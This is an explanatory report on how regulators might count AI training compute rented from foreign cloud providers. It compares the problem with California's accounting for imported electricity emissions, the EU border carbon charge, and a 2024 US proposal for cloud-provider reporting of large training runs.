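# Accounting for AI Training Compute Bought from Providers Outside a Regulated Jurisdiction

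## What is counted when training compute is bought abroad

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, measured in arithmetic operations. Several governments use it to decide which models and companies fall under their AI rules, and some proposals would also limit how much of it a company may use. Both kinds of rule require a figure for each company or model. That figure is fairly easy to get when a company trains on its own chips in its own country. But when a company rents chips in another country, someone has to decide whose compute it is.

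### Training runs and rented chips

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A training run sets these weights. Chips repeatedly pass data through the network, compare the output with the desired one and adjust the weights slightly, often for weeks or months. This mostly involves multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Large runs now take 10^25 FLOP or more (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). When the run ends, the developer (the company that trains the model) has a file of weights that it can copy anywhere. Using the finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, takes further compute.

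Developers either own the chips they train on or rent them, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes renting as the more common route. The provider, the company that operates the data centre, keeps the chips, and the developer sends them instructions over a network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of rental. Providers bill on-demand rental by the second or the hour, while customers book reserved machines for days or months. Neither form requires the developer to be near the chips, and large American providers such as Microsoft and Amazon run data centres in many countries. A developer can also move a training run to another country partway through by saving the half-trained weights, copying the file to a second data centre and resuming there.

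### Why regulators count compute

Regulators are interested in compute because it correlates with capability. Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, in a pattern regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. But the correlation is imperfect, because better algorithms get the same performance out of less compute, and a small specialised model can still be dangerous. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, therefore recommend using a compute threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. A training figure also leaves out inference compute, which developers can use to improve performance too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the two together in a weighted sum. A high training threshold has the advantage of exempting nearly everyone, since according to *Domestic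 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies could carry out training runs at the frontier, and only once or twice a year.

The remaining reasons are practical. Sastry and colleagues call them detectability, excludability and quantifiability. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so it is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can shut a user out, most crudely by disconnecting the network, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Chips also come in whole units with known speeds, so officials can count them. Detectability may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents. Those models are small by frontier standards, but if the method scales, large training runs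 may no longer have to take place in one large building.

All three properties depend on who holds the chips. A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil and order the operator to cut off a customer or hand over the logs. When a developer rents chips across the border, those powers belong to the foreign government. Even if a data centre is visible, an observer can't tell from that whose model is training inside it, because the provider and its customer hold that information.

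The home government may still have some authority over the companies involved. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Hawkins and colleagues that separates three bases for a state's claim on compute: the territory where the chips are located, the nationality of the provider, and the nationality of the company that sold the chips. The first two can give very different totals. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) combines an estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States with a review of who operates data centres elsewhere, and estimates that US law might reach about 76%. That figure is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity. It also covers only possible legal claims and doesn't show who trained what.

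### The basic formula

For a training run on known hardware, the calculation has four terms:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100-class chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If they achieve 40% of the peak, 10,000 of them perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^18 FLOP per second. Over 87 days, or about 7.5 million seconds, that comes to about 3×10^25 FLOP.

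The provider's bill shows the number of chips and the time, but often not the utilisation, or share of peak speed, so somebody has to assume it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a public database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. For the same 10,000 chips over the same 87 days, 30% yields about 2.3×10^25 FLOP and 50% about 3.8×10^25. Under a limit of 3×10^25 FLOP, the assumed utilisation alone would determine whether the developer had broken the rule. A regulator also has to know which number format the developer used, because a chip's peak speed is higher for less precise numbers. Epoch AI had to assume both the format and the utilisation for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Using roughly 2,500 chip-days and a utilisation of 30%, it estimated 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

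The developer can also calculate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 12.5 trillion tokens comes to 3×10^25 FLOP, the same as the cluster above. A regulator with both estimates could check one against the other. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data, so a provider on its own can use only the hardware formula.

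*Governing Through the Cloud* uses the term "compute budget" for the amount of computation a rented cluster could perform in the time booked. This is an upper limit on the compute used in any one training run. A customer can use that budget for one large training run, several small experiments or inference, and the bill looks much the same.

### One training run, three figures

Suppose a developer headquartered in a regulated jurisdiction trains one model with 4×10^25 FLOP. It does the first 1×10^25 in a data centre at home, copies the partly trained weights abroad, and buys the other 3×10^25 from a foreign provider. The jurisdiction has a limit of 2×10^25, and the developer trains nothing else that year. Whether it has kept to the limit depends on which of three counting methods the law uses.

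| Method | The regulator charges the compute to | Figure recorded | Against a limit of 2×10^25 | How the developer can lower the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial counting | the jurisdiction in which the chips stand | 1×10^25 | within it | move more of the run abroad |
| Purchaser counting | the company, or corporate group, that buys and uses the compute | 4×10^25 | double | have an unrelated company sign the foreign contract |
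| Market counting | the model, when the developer offers it in the jurisdiction | 4×10^25 if on offer, otherwise nothing | double, or no entry | keep the model off the home market |

Territorial counting is the easiest to check because the regulator can send an inspector to every chip it counts, but it misses three quarters of this run. Even if both countries had a territorial limit of 2×10^25, the developer could perform half of the run in each without breaking either limit.

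Purchaser counting gives the full 4×10^25 wherever the chips are, so a developer cannot lower its count by moving the work abroad. However, no provider sees that total. The home provider's records show 1×10^25 and the foreign provider's show 3×10^25, and only the developer can add them up without help. The method also depends on the regulator knowing who the buyer is. Counting by corporate group covers compute rented through a subsidiary, but it misses compute rented through a cooperating company with no ownership tie to the developer, unless the regulator finds out who actually uses the chips.

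Market counting includes all the compute that went into a finished model, regardless of where the model was trained or whose name is on the contract. Foreign developers that want to sell in the jurisdiction face the same rule as domestic ones. Developers control whether, and in what form, they offer a model there, but it can be unclear whether a model is on offer in a jurisdiction because models are easy to copy from one country to another. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites an argument by Yew and colleagues that companies are likely to exploit the geographical scope of the EU AI Act by serving European customers while staying outside its requirements.

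Whether a developer's withdrawal from the market counts as a failure depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to protect people in the jurisdiction from unexamined models, withdrawal roughly achieves that. But if it is meant to limit training worldwide, withdrawal doesn't help, because the recorded compute falls from 4×10^25 operations to zero while the amount of training stays the same.

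### Moved training and moved paperwork

Economists who study California's electricity imports distinguish two ways in which an apparent emissions reduction under a regional rule can be partly or wholly unreal. The first is leakage, which Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, define as a shift of production and its emissions from the regulated region to unregulated neighbours. The second is contract shuffling, known in the electricity trade as resource shuffling. Bailey, Borenstein and colleagues (2012), in *Resource Shuffling in California's Greenhouse Gas Emissions Cap-and-Trade Market*, describe this as a buyer changing the designated source of its imports while production and emissions in the exporting regions stay the same.

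Compute can leak in the same sense. Suppose the developer would have performed all 4×10^25 FLOP at home without a territorial limit, but moves 3×10^25 abroad because of one. Compute in the regulated area falls by 3×10^25, compute abroad rises by the same amount, and the total does not change, so leakage is 100%. If the developer had instead trained a smaller model, with 1×10^25 FLOP at home and 2×10^25 abroad, the total would have fallen from 4×10^25 to 3×10^25. Two thirds of the fall at home would then have leaked, and one third would have been a real reduction.

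Contract shuffling lowers the reported figure without changing the physical training run. Under purchaser counting, the developer's figure is 4×10^25. The developer then asks an independent company abroad to sign the lease for the foreign chips. The run still uses the same chips in the same building, the developer's engineers still direct it, and the developer's servers still receive the weights, but the developer now reports 1×10^25.

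Economists often treat shuffling as one cause of leakage, which is reasonable if the only aim is to measure how far the total fell. Separating them helps enforcement because they leave different evidence. Training that moves leaves physical traces, such as chip shipments and rising demand for power at the new site. When only the paperwork moves, the evidence is in contracts and company registers, and satellite images don't help. Under purchaser counting, leakage can also happen without any evasion, because training moves to another company if the developer obeys the limit and a foreign rival outside the rule trains the larger model instead.

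### Chips, FLOP and the rules that limit them

The running example limits FLOP, which measure work done, but some laws limit chips, which provide the capacity to do that work. Pistillo and colleagues compare the compute that goes into a model with the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed. In what follows, a stock is the set of chips that a company holds or can use at a given moment, measured by their number or combined speed, and a flow is the FLOP that those chips perform over a period. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, match total FLOP to thresholds on training runs and speed to caps on what a provider may make available to a customer.

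A limit on the stock of chips and a limit on the flow of computation are poor substitutes for each other. A developer allowed only 5,000 chips, half as many as in the worked example, can still perform 3×10^25 FLOP, but it needs 174 days instead of 87. If it keeps those chips busy for a whole year, it reaches about 6.3×10^25 FLOP. A limit on the stock therefore slows a developer down, which may be all that the lawmaker wants, but it does not cap the size of a model unless it also limits the time. A limit on the flow lets a company assemble an enormous cluster, as long as the company does not run it for too long. Such a limit must also specify the period or the model to which the count applies.

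Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set separate thresholds for computing clusters and training runs. Companies had to report clusters that had fast internal networking and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second. The threshold for training runs was 10^26 operations, which a cluster with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second would perform in about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

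Lawmakers and researchers have attached three main instruments to compute figures. A reporting threshold is an amount of compute above which a developer or provider must inform the regulator, though the training may go ahead. A fixed allowance lets its holder use a stated amount of compute in a given period, but the holder may not sell the allowance. A tradable credit is an allowance, or a certified saving, that its holder may sell to another company.

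A wrong count does more damage under a fixed allowance than under a reporting threshold, and more still under tradable credits. With territorial counting and a reporting threshold of 2×10^25 FLOP, the developer in the example files no report, and the regulator does not learn about one model. With a fixed allowance of the same size, the developer trains with twice the compute the rule was meant to permit. With tradable credits, the developer has, on paper, 1×10^25 FLOP to spare, which it can sell to a competitor. The competitor is then permitted to use that much more compute for training at home.

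## How California counts the emissions of imported electricity

California has had tradable allowances for greenhouse gas emissions since 2013. They cover emissions from generating electricity, much of which happens in other states. Electricity differs from compute in several ways, but the accounting problem is similar because the buyer is inside the jurisdiction, the plant is outside it, and the regulator has to rely largely on the contract between them.

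The programme goes back to AB 32, a 2006 law that required the state to cut its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs it, caps total emissions and issues allowances up to the cap. A covered company surrenders one allowance for each tonne of emissions it is responsible for and may buy or sell them. The cap first covered industrial plants and electricity. In 2015 CARB added transport fuels and natural gas, which brought coverage to about 85% of the state's emissions. CARB now calls the programme Cap-and-Invest.

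California shares a grid with all or part of 13 other western states, two Canadian provinces and a small part of Mexico. Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins (2013), in *Downstream regulation of CO2 emissions in California's electricity sector*, put imports at about a third of the state's electricity supply in 2008 and half of the sector's emissions. Counting only emissions produced within the state would have missed that half and rewarded utilities for running their own gas plants less and importing more coal power, so the legislature told CARB to count emissions from all electricity consumed in the state.

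### The first deliverer

CARB has no authority over a coal plant in Utah, so it regulates the company that brings the power into California. The rule applies to the "first deliverer" of electricity to the California grid (sometimes called the "first jurisdictional deliverer"), which is the plant's operator for power generated in the state and usually a utility or trading company for imports. Scheduled power carries an electronic tag that records its path, and CARB looks for the company on the segment that crosses the state line (Rossi and Smith 2014, *Electric Power Resource "Shuffling" and Subnational Carbon Regulation*). California thus uses territorial counting for in-state power and something close to purchaser counting for imports.

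An importer's emissions are the amount of power it imports multiplied by an emission factor, in tonnes of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour (MWh). The factor is difficult to determine because electricity flows through the whole grid, so nobody can trace what arrives in Los Angeles to a particular plant. An importer may treat power as "specified" and use a plant's own factor if it can document that the plant was running in the hour in question, that the importer had rights to the plant's output, and that the importer scheduled the same amount of power into California from the plant's part of the grid. All other imports are "unspecified", and CARB assigns them a default factor of 0.428 tonnes per MWh.

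CARB calculated that figure for its 2010 reporting rules, using data from 2006 to 2008. It wanted to estimate the emissions of the plants that would generate more if California bought one more MWh. It took plants that ran below 60% of their capacity, left out wind, solar, hydropower and all coal, and divided the remaining plants' emissions by their output. The result is close to the emission rate of a fairly clean gas plant. In CARB's *Analysis of the Default Emissions Factor for the Reporting of Unspecified Electricity* (2026), staff repeated the calculation with data from 2017 to 2022, got 0.440, and proposed no change to the figure in that round of amendments. The amendments took effect on 1 September 2026, according to CARB's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2026).

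The figure's stability depends on leaving out coal. When staff added coal plants and combined heat and power plants that ran below 60% of capacity, the default rose by 20–50%, to roughly 0.51 to 0.64. The choice of 60% matters less, since a 40% cut-off gave 0.48 and an 80% cut-off gave 0.424. In its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Regulation for the Mandatory Reporting* (2026), the Southern California Public Power Authority, which represents public utilities in the region, asked CARB to publish the underlying data and to allow source-specific factors where better data exist.

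### What a default value does to incentives

An importer that could document its source can instead let the paperwork lapse and take the default, so it in effect reports the lower of the plant's own factor and the default. The table shows the result for one terawatt-hour (TWh, a million MWh) from three kinds of plant.

| Plant and actual factor | Actual emissions (tonnes) | Reported, default 0.2 | Reported, default 0.428 | Reported, default 1.0 |
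|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 428,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Gas, 0.45 | 450,000 | 200,000 | 428,000 | 450,000 |
| Hydropower, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the default at 0.428, the coal importer saves 572,000 allowances by not saying where its power comes from. The industry calls this laundering. Bushnell and colleagues describe an easy method in which the importer sells the power to another trader and buys the same quantity back, so that it no longer has rights to the plant's output. They note that California imported more than 20 TWh of specified coal power in 2009, and estimate that relabelling all of it as unspecified would have cut reported emissions by about 10 million tonnes. Rossi and Smith report that a large Arizona utility, which got 38% of its power from coal, told the market to treat purchases from any of its plants as unspecified.

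A default of 1.0 tons of CO2 per megawatt-hour, about the level of an efficient coal plant, removes the gain from passing off coal power as power from an unknown source. But it also overcharges honest importers. A buyer who gets a gas plant's power through an exchange may have no way to learn the source, and would then need more than twice as many allowances as the plant's emissions justify.

Setting the default at an average doesn't solve this, because importers of cleaner power can still report lower emissions by specifying their source. Suppose the three plants in the table each export 1 TWh, and CARB sets the default at their mean, 0.48. The hydropower and gas importers both specify, because their plants emit less than the default. Only the coal importer uses the default, reporting 0.48 for power that emits 1.0.

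### Swapping coal for hydropower

Unlike laundering, which hides the source of the power, contract shuffling works even when every importer names its source correctly. Suppose a Californian utility buys 1 TWh a year from a coal plant in Nevada and surrenders allowances for a million tonnes, while a utility in another western state buys the same amount from an existing dam and pays nothing for carbon. If the two exchange contracts, the Californian utility reports zero emissions from this power. At an assumed allowance price of $20 a tonne, it saves $20 million a year, part of which it can offer the other utility for agreeing to the exchange.

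The coal plant burns as much coal as before and the dam releases the same amount of water. California's reported emissions have fallen by a million tonnes, but actual emissions haven't fallen. Rossi and Smith point out that actual emissions may rise slightly if the coal power travels further to its new customers and more of it is lost on the way. A higher default would make no difference because both contracts are for specified power. The case would be different if the Californian utility had paid for a new wind farm, because that would add clean power to the grid.

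Shuffling on this scale requires enough clean power outside the state and enough buyers willing to take the dirty power instead. Bushnell and colleagues compare it to a consumer boycott that fails because other customers buy what the boycotters refuse. In their reconstruction of 2007, far more clean power was available than California would have needed to replace its coal power on paper. California consumed about 53 TWh of coal power, while plants elsewhere in the western United States generated some 178 TWh from hydropower, nuclear and other sources modeled as emission-free. Most of that 178 TWh went to customers outside California.

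### The ban and its thirteen exceptions

CARB anticipated the problem and prohibited resource shuffling in its first rules. The definition covered "any plan, scheme, or artifice" to get credit for emission reductions that had not happened. Each importer also had to attest in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had not engaged in the practice.

Importers complained that they couldn't tell what they were swearing to. After CARB held a meeting on the rules in May 2012, 22 participants sent in comments, most of them about the vague definition of resource shuffling. The utility Pacific Gas & Electric gave the clearest example, which Rossi and Smith recount. Utilities normally buy the cheapest power available. Once the price of high-emission power includes the cost of allowances, low-emission power may become the cheapest. If a utility then buys it and the seller sends its dirtier power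 to another buyer, the utility has responded to the carbon price as intended but may also have committed resource shuffling.

In August 2012 Philip Moeller, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate wholesale power, wrote to California's governor asking the state to suspend enforcement. He argued that a vague offence combined with a threat of prosecution for perjury could discourage companies from selling to California. A ban on certain trades at the state line also raised a question of jurisdiction, because it affects which plants run in other states. CARB's chair, Mary Nichols, replied within days that the agency would suspend the attestation for the first eighteen months of trading.

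That September, CARB's independent advisers, Bailey and colleagues, thought it would be very difficult to tell a trade made to shuffle emissions from one made for ordinary commercial reasons. They recommended that CARB list the conduct it meant to punish and declare everything else legal. In October 2012 CARB instead proposed thirteen "safe harbours", types of transaction that do not count as shuffling, and kept a general ban on the rest. Its draft rules of July 2013 dropped the attestation and redefined shuffling as substituting lower-emission deliveries for higher-emission ones to reduce the importer's allowance bill.

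The new definition depends on the importer's motive, and the safe harbours allow many motives. Rossi (2014), in *Resource Shuffling and Wholesale Power Markets*, lists several, including purchases that meet the state's renewable energy quota, compliance with other laws, transmission constraints and short-term trading. Another covers power that replaces a contract the utility ended for a reason other than the cost of allowances. Danny Cullenward and David Weiskopf, whose criticism Rossi and Smith report, objected that an importer would need only a plausible story about some other motive. Utilities often did have another motive, because a separate California law, SB 1368, forbids them to sign new long-term contracts with high-emitting plants that run most of the time. A utility leaving a coal contract could therefore say that state policy was pushing it out of coal anyway.

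### What the models predicted

Bushnell and colleagues modeled the western power market using 2007 data, with 419 generating units and 80 representative periods of the year. Without a carbon price, the model produced total emissions of 347 million tonnes, compared with 341 million in the records. They then imposed a cap and examined how production changed. In the first-deliverer versions, the cap required emissions associated with California's consumption to fall from 108 million tonnes to about 92 million (a 15% cut) or 81 million (25%). In the version that covered only in-state plants, the same percentage cuts applied to a base of 41 million tonnes.

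| Rule | Allowance price, 15% cut | Change in western emissions, 15% cut (million tonnes) | Allowance price, 25% cut | Change in western emissions, 25% cut (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-state plants only | $12.77 | −0.9 | $21.00 | −1.3 |
| First deliverer, default 0.428 | $0 | 0 | $43.14 | −3.0 |
| First deliverer, default 1.0 | $0 | 0 | $48.96 | −1.8 |
| Cap on the whole western grid | $35.26 | −16.2 | $40.51 | −27.0 |

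With a 15% cut, importers met the whole obligation on paper, allowances were worth nothing, and no plant changed its output. When the default was 0.428, importers brought in coal power without a long-term contract as unspecified power. When it was 1.0, they specified their sources and switched from coal contracts to gas contracts. With a 25% cut, relabelling no longer covered the whole obligation, but real reductions made up only 7% to 11% of the 27 million tonnes required. According to the paper's text, the higher default produced the larger real reduction, but its results table shows the reverse, so the paper doesn't settle which default works better.

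These runs already assumed fairly strict enforcement. Utilities had to keep taking power from coal plants they owned or had contracts with, and nobody could redirect hydropower to California. Those restrictions still left out about 32 TWh of coal power. With a 25% cut and a default of 1.0, releasing utilities from their coal contracts lowered the allowance price from $48 to under $21. Also letting in 10% more hydropower and similar output from the Northwest lowered it to zero.

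Oil refineries and cement works buy allowances from the same pool as utilities. If utilities meet their obligation by rearranging contracts, they leave more allowances for other industries, which lowers the price and gives those industries less reason to reduce emissions.

Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2012), in *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Initiatives*, used a much broader general equilibrium model, which calculates how prices and production adjust across whole economies, covering 15 American and 15 foreign regions. They simulated a 5% cut in California's emissions and defined leakage as the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the fall in California. With no charge on imported electricity, leakage was 46% and the allowance price was $12. When importers had to surrender allowances but could shuffle freely, leakage was 48% and the price was $22. Banning shuffling cut leakage to 1.5%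 and raised the price to $65.

The second result matches Bushnell and colleagues' finding that if importers can shuffle, charging them for emissions hardly improves on ignoring imports. It is an upper bound, since the model has no limits on transmission and lets each exporting state send California all its cleanest power first. The 1.5% figure needs more caution, because Caron and colleagues represented the ban by freezing the emission factor of each state's exports and the mix of states they came from. They therefore assumed a ban that works perfectly and didn't test whether CARB could enforce one. The total is also low because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Measured as shares of California's own reduction, emissions fell by 35% in the states that export power to California and rose by 29% in the rest of the country and 7% abroad.

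### What happened after 2013

In February 2020, CARB said it had found no evidence of resource shuffling. Its *Review of Potential for Resource Shuffling in the Electricity Sector* points out that two-thirds of the coal capacity once under contract to California had closed, and that there were plans to close the remaining plants or change their fuel. Emissions from electricity serving the state fell by 30% between 2013 and 2017. Coal generation across the western states fell by about a quarter between 2013 and 2018, and total emissions fell too. If utilities had only been exchanging contracts, one would expect the coal plants to have kept running for other customers.

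This is decent evidence against the worst forecasts, because a demolished coal plant has no output to sell to Arizona. But a falling total doesn't show how far it would have fallen without shuffling, and CARB says cheaper gas and renewables contributed to the decline. The owners of a plant that closed in 2019 could also have spent six years selling its coal power to other states while California recorded a reduction.

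*Leakage in California's Carbon Market* (Cullenward, 2014) examines individual trades and concludes that emissions had already leaked at a large scale. Rossi gives the figures for three coal plants. Southern California Edison sold its share of two units at Four Corners in New Mexico, which an Arizona utility kept running. California's Department of Water Resources stopped taking power from Reid Gardner in Nevada, and Los Angeles planned to leave the Navajo plant in Arizona. Cullenward estimated the total leakage from these changes up to 2020 at 33.5 million tonnes if gas plants supplied the replacement power, and 58.9 million if zero-emission sources did. The second figure is higher because California records a larger reduction when the replacement power is cleaner, even though the coal plants keep running. Both totals assume that other companies would continue generating the coal power,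 so they would be lower if any of the plants closed before 2020.

CARB and Cullenward disagree partly about the definition of shuffling. To Cullenward, a utility that replaces a high-emission contract with a low-emission one has shuffled, whatever its reasons. Under CARB's rules, the same switch is not shuffling if it fits a safe harbour. They could therefore agree on every fact about Four Corners and still report opposite findings. CARB does accept that leakage can happen in other ways. In 2015 it found that a real-time power market shared with other states was undercounting the emissions of deliveries to California, and the market's operator introduced new accounting rules in late 2018.

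Lo Prete and colleagues tried to measure the effect for 2013 to 2016. They matched western gas and coal plants with plants on the eastern and Texas grids, which exchange little power with the West, by how heavily each had run at different times of day in 2009–2010. Relative to their matches, California's gas plants ran 8.9% less during daylight once the programme began, while coal plants in parts of the West outside California ran more. That looks like leakage, but the increase in coal was larger in the evening, so it doesn't line up well with the daytime drop in gas. California was also adding a lot of solar power in those years, which would also have displaced gas during the day.

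The study measures leakage as one minus the ratio of the fall in western emissions to the fall in the emissions California regulates. In a companion simulation for 2013, regulated emissions fell by 12.9 million tonnes and western emissions by less than a million, which gives 94% leakage. The statistical estimates are much less precise, at 41–218% for 2013 and 17–177% for 2016, and values above 100% mean that total western emissions rose. The simulation gave 96% and 83% for those years on a comparable set of plants. The lower ends of the statistical ranges would be consistent with contracts being harder to rearrange than the simulation assumes.

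Neither range includes zero, but this is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems, because Lo Prete and colleagues used only seasons and times of day in which gas output fell in California and coal output rose in at least one other region. This excludes periods that would have counted against leakage. They also had to take part of the change in import emissions from the simulation. The study makes some leakage likely but provides little evidence of how much. Citing 2021 work by Fowlie and colleagues, Lo Prete and colleagues suggest restricting importers' ability to claim the default value, since the extra coal generation may have reached California as unspecified power.

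### Goods at the European Union's border

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges for emissions from making imported cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers only had to report these emissions from October 2023, and charging began in January 2026. An importer declares the emissions from making that year's imports and surrenders certificates to cover them, at a price that follows the EU's carbon market. It can subtract a carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

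The foreign manufacturer can supply figures for its own plant, which an independent verifier must check. Without those data, the importer uses a default value. The 2023 regulation sets the default at the exporting country's average emission intensity plus a mark-up, so a manufacturer gains from withholding its data only if its plant's emission intensity is above the default. California's default, by contrast, is close to the emission intensity of a clean gas plant, so every coal plant gains from using it.

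The mark-up doesn't prevent swapping. A steelmaker with one furnace that melts scrap using electricity and another that burns coal can ship the first furnace's steel to Europe and sell the second's elsewhere. It declares accurate figures and produces the same steel as before. The regulation allows the European Commission to act against circumvention, defined as a change in trade patterns with no sufficient economic justification other than avoiding the charge. This is again a test of motive, and the steelmaker can reply that it sends low-emission steel to the customers who pay most for it.

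No one knows yet how much shuffling has taken place. Importers' first annual declarations, for goods that arrived in 2026, are not due until 2027. Even a large fall in declared emissions will be hard to interpret at first, because the declarations cover only goods shipped to Europe and omit the coal-fired steel that the steelmaker sells elsewhere.

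## What cloud providers can measure and report

Compute is easier to trace than electricity because cloud providers bill their customers and so keep records of which chips each account rented and for how long. Between 2023 and 2025 the US government tried to use those records to learn about large training runs by foreign developers.

### The American proposal of 2024

Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the Department of Commerce. Because foreign developers were harder to regulate directly, the order directed the department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to report those developers' training runs above the same threshold.

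Much of the department's plan, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), concerned know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider establishes who is renting its machines. The checks originated in Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers for attacks and move on before investigators can identify them. Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to identify the beneficial owners of each corporate customer, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it.

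The AI part of the proposal also required providers to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal gave no FLOP figure because the department meant to publish the technical conditions separately and revise them as the technology changed. A report had to name the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations, and give the type of chip and the expected start and end dates. It also had to describe how the customer protected its trained weights, which a provider was unlikely to know without asking. An American company that invested in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits also had to report once it had reason to believe that the developer would use them to train such a model.

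The proposal gave a provider 15 days to file. It also covered foreign resellers, which rent American capacity and rent it out again. Suppose a European developer signs with a reseller in Singapore on 1 March. The reseller has until 16 March to report to its American provider, which has until 31 March to file that report with the department. If the reseller fails to comply and doesn't correct the problem, the provider must suspend service to it. The duty falls on a company within the regulator's reach, as it does with California's first deliverers.

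The department left American providers' foreign subsidiaries out of the proposal after commenters argued that the 2021 order did not extend to them. A developer that rented chips from such a subsidiary could therefore stay out of the reports, unless the subsidiary qualified as a reseller. A foreign developer could also have an American company sign the contract. The proposal covered transactions on behalf of a foreign person only if the provider knew about the arrangement or had good reason to suspect it.

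When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the rule was still a proposal, so no provider had had to file a training report under it. The revocation removed the mandate for those reports but left in place the 2021 order, the original basis for the customer checks. It is unclear whether the department will finish, rewrite or withdraw the proposal. Later US customer checks rest on export-control law rather than the 2021 order. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari credits Executive Order 14110 with demonstrating that reporting by cloud providers is operationally feasible. That seems too generous, because the scheme never got beyond a draft.

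### From a bill to an estimate

The technical case for such reports comes mainly from *Governing Through the Cloud*, for which Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. A provider can make a first estimate from its billing records, using the formula for known hardware:

1. The booking shows the type and number of chips. Here the customer has 10,000 H100-class chips, with a combined peak speed of 10^19 FLOP per second.
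2. The billing system shows the time. The customer keeps the chips for 23 days, or about 5.5 million chip-hours, in which they could perform 2×10^25 FLOP at full speed.
3. The provider multiplies this by an assumed utilisation. At 40%, the estimate is 0.8×10^25 FLOP.
4. Where it has measurements of what the chips did, the provider uses them in place of the assumption.

A provider can get the measurements for the fourth step from several sources. Chips contain performance counters, which engineers use to find faults, and these record data such as the number of instructions executed. A provider can also measure how busy a chip's processing units are, or how fast data moves in and out of its memory, and infer the number of operations from that. Some of these readings require access to software on the rented machine. A provider without this access can still measure each machine's power draw and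 the traffic between machines. The traffic also shows which machines are working together, so the provider can avoid adding up unrelated jobs.

Each method has its own errors. The billing estimate is too high if the customer leaves chips idle, and it depends on the peak speed the provider assumes. Heim and colleagues say that reaching 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a peak of about 6.3×10^14 FLOP per second. With the peak speed used in the list above, about 38,000 would be enough. One competent estimate can therefore exceed another by more than half, even when nobody is cheating. Power draw is a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done, and moving data also uses electricity. Counters are much more precise, but they include failed runs and side experiments, so they too give only an upper limit.

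### Telling training from inference

A cloud provider can often tell, without opening a customer's files, whether the customer is training a model or running inference. The bill doesn't show this, but the two kinds of work use the machines differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. The provider sees steady, heavy chip use, regular bursts of traffic between the chips and little traffic with the internet. During inference, the machines constantly exchange data with users outside the data centre. The load usually rises and falls with demand, and each copy of the model needs comparatively few chips.

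The published tests are encouraging, but their conditions were fairly different from those a regulator would face. Researchers trained classifiers on technical data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT, and the classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. A regulator needs to distinguish training from inference, which is not quite the same task. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, so the data were probably tidier than a commercial provider's.

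Even 95% accuracy may be too low when reportable runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are reportable training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the reportable runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 19 reportable runs and 49 other jobs, so most of the reports would be mistaken. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the few customers whose booking is large enough for a frontier training run, asking them what they intend to do, and using the classifier to check the answer. If the classifier's result contradicts the answer or is inconclusive, the provider investigates further.

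Customers may also try to disguise a run, for example by using the chips less efficiently or creating misleading network traffic. On a run worth tens of millions of dollars, the added cost could outweigh the benefit. But Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against customers trying to fool them. Ordinary changes in training methods also make training harder to identify. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so part of the training looks like inference.

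### Compute outside a provider's view

A provider can measure only its own machines, so it will miss part of a training run that a developer splits between competing providers, which have commercial reasons not to tell each other about their customers. This resembles structuring, the bank regulators' term for breaking up a large payment to keep each part below the reporting limit.

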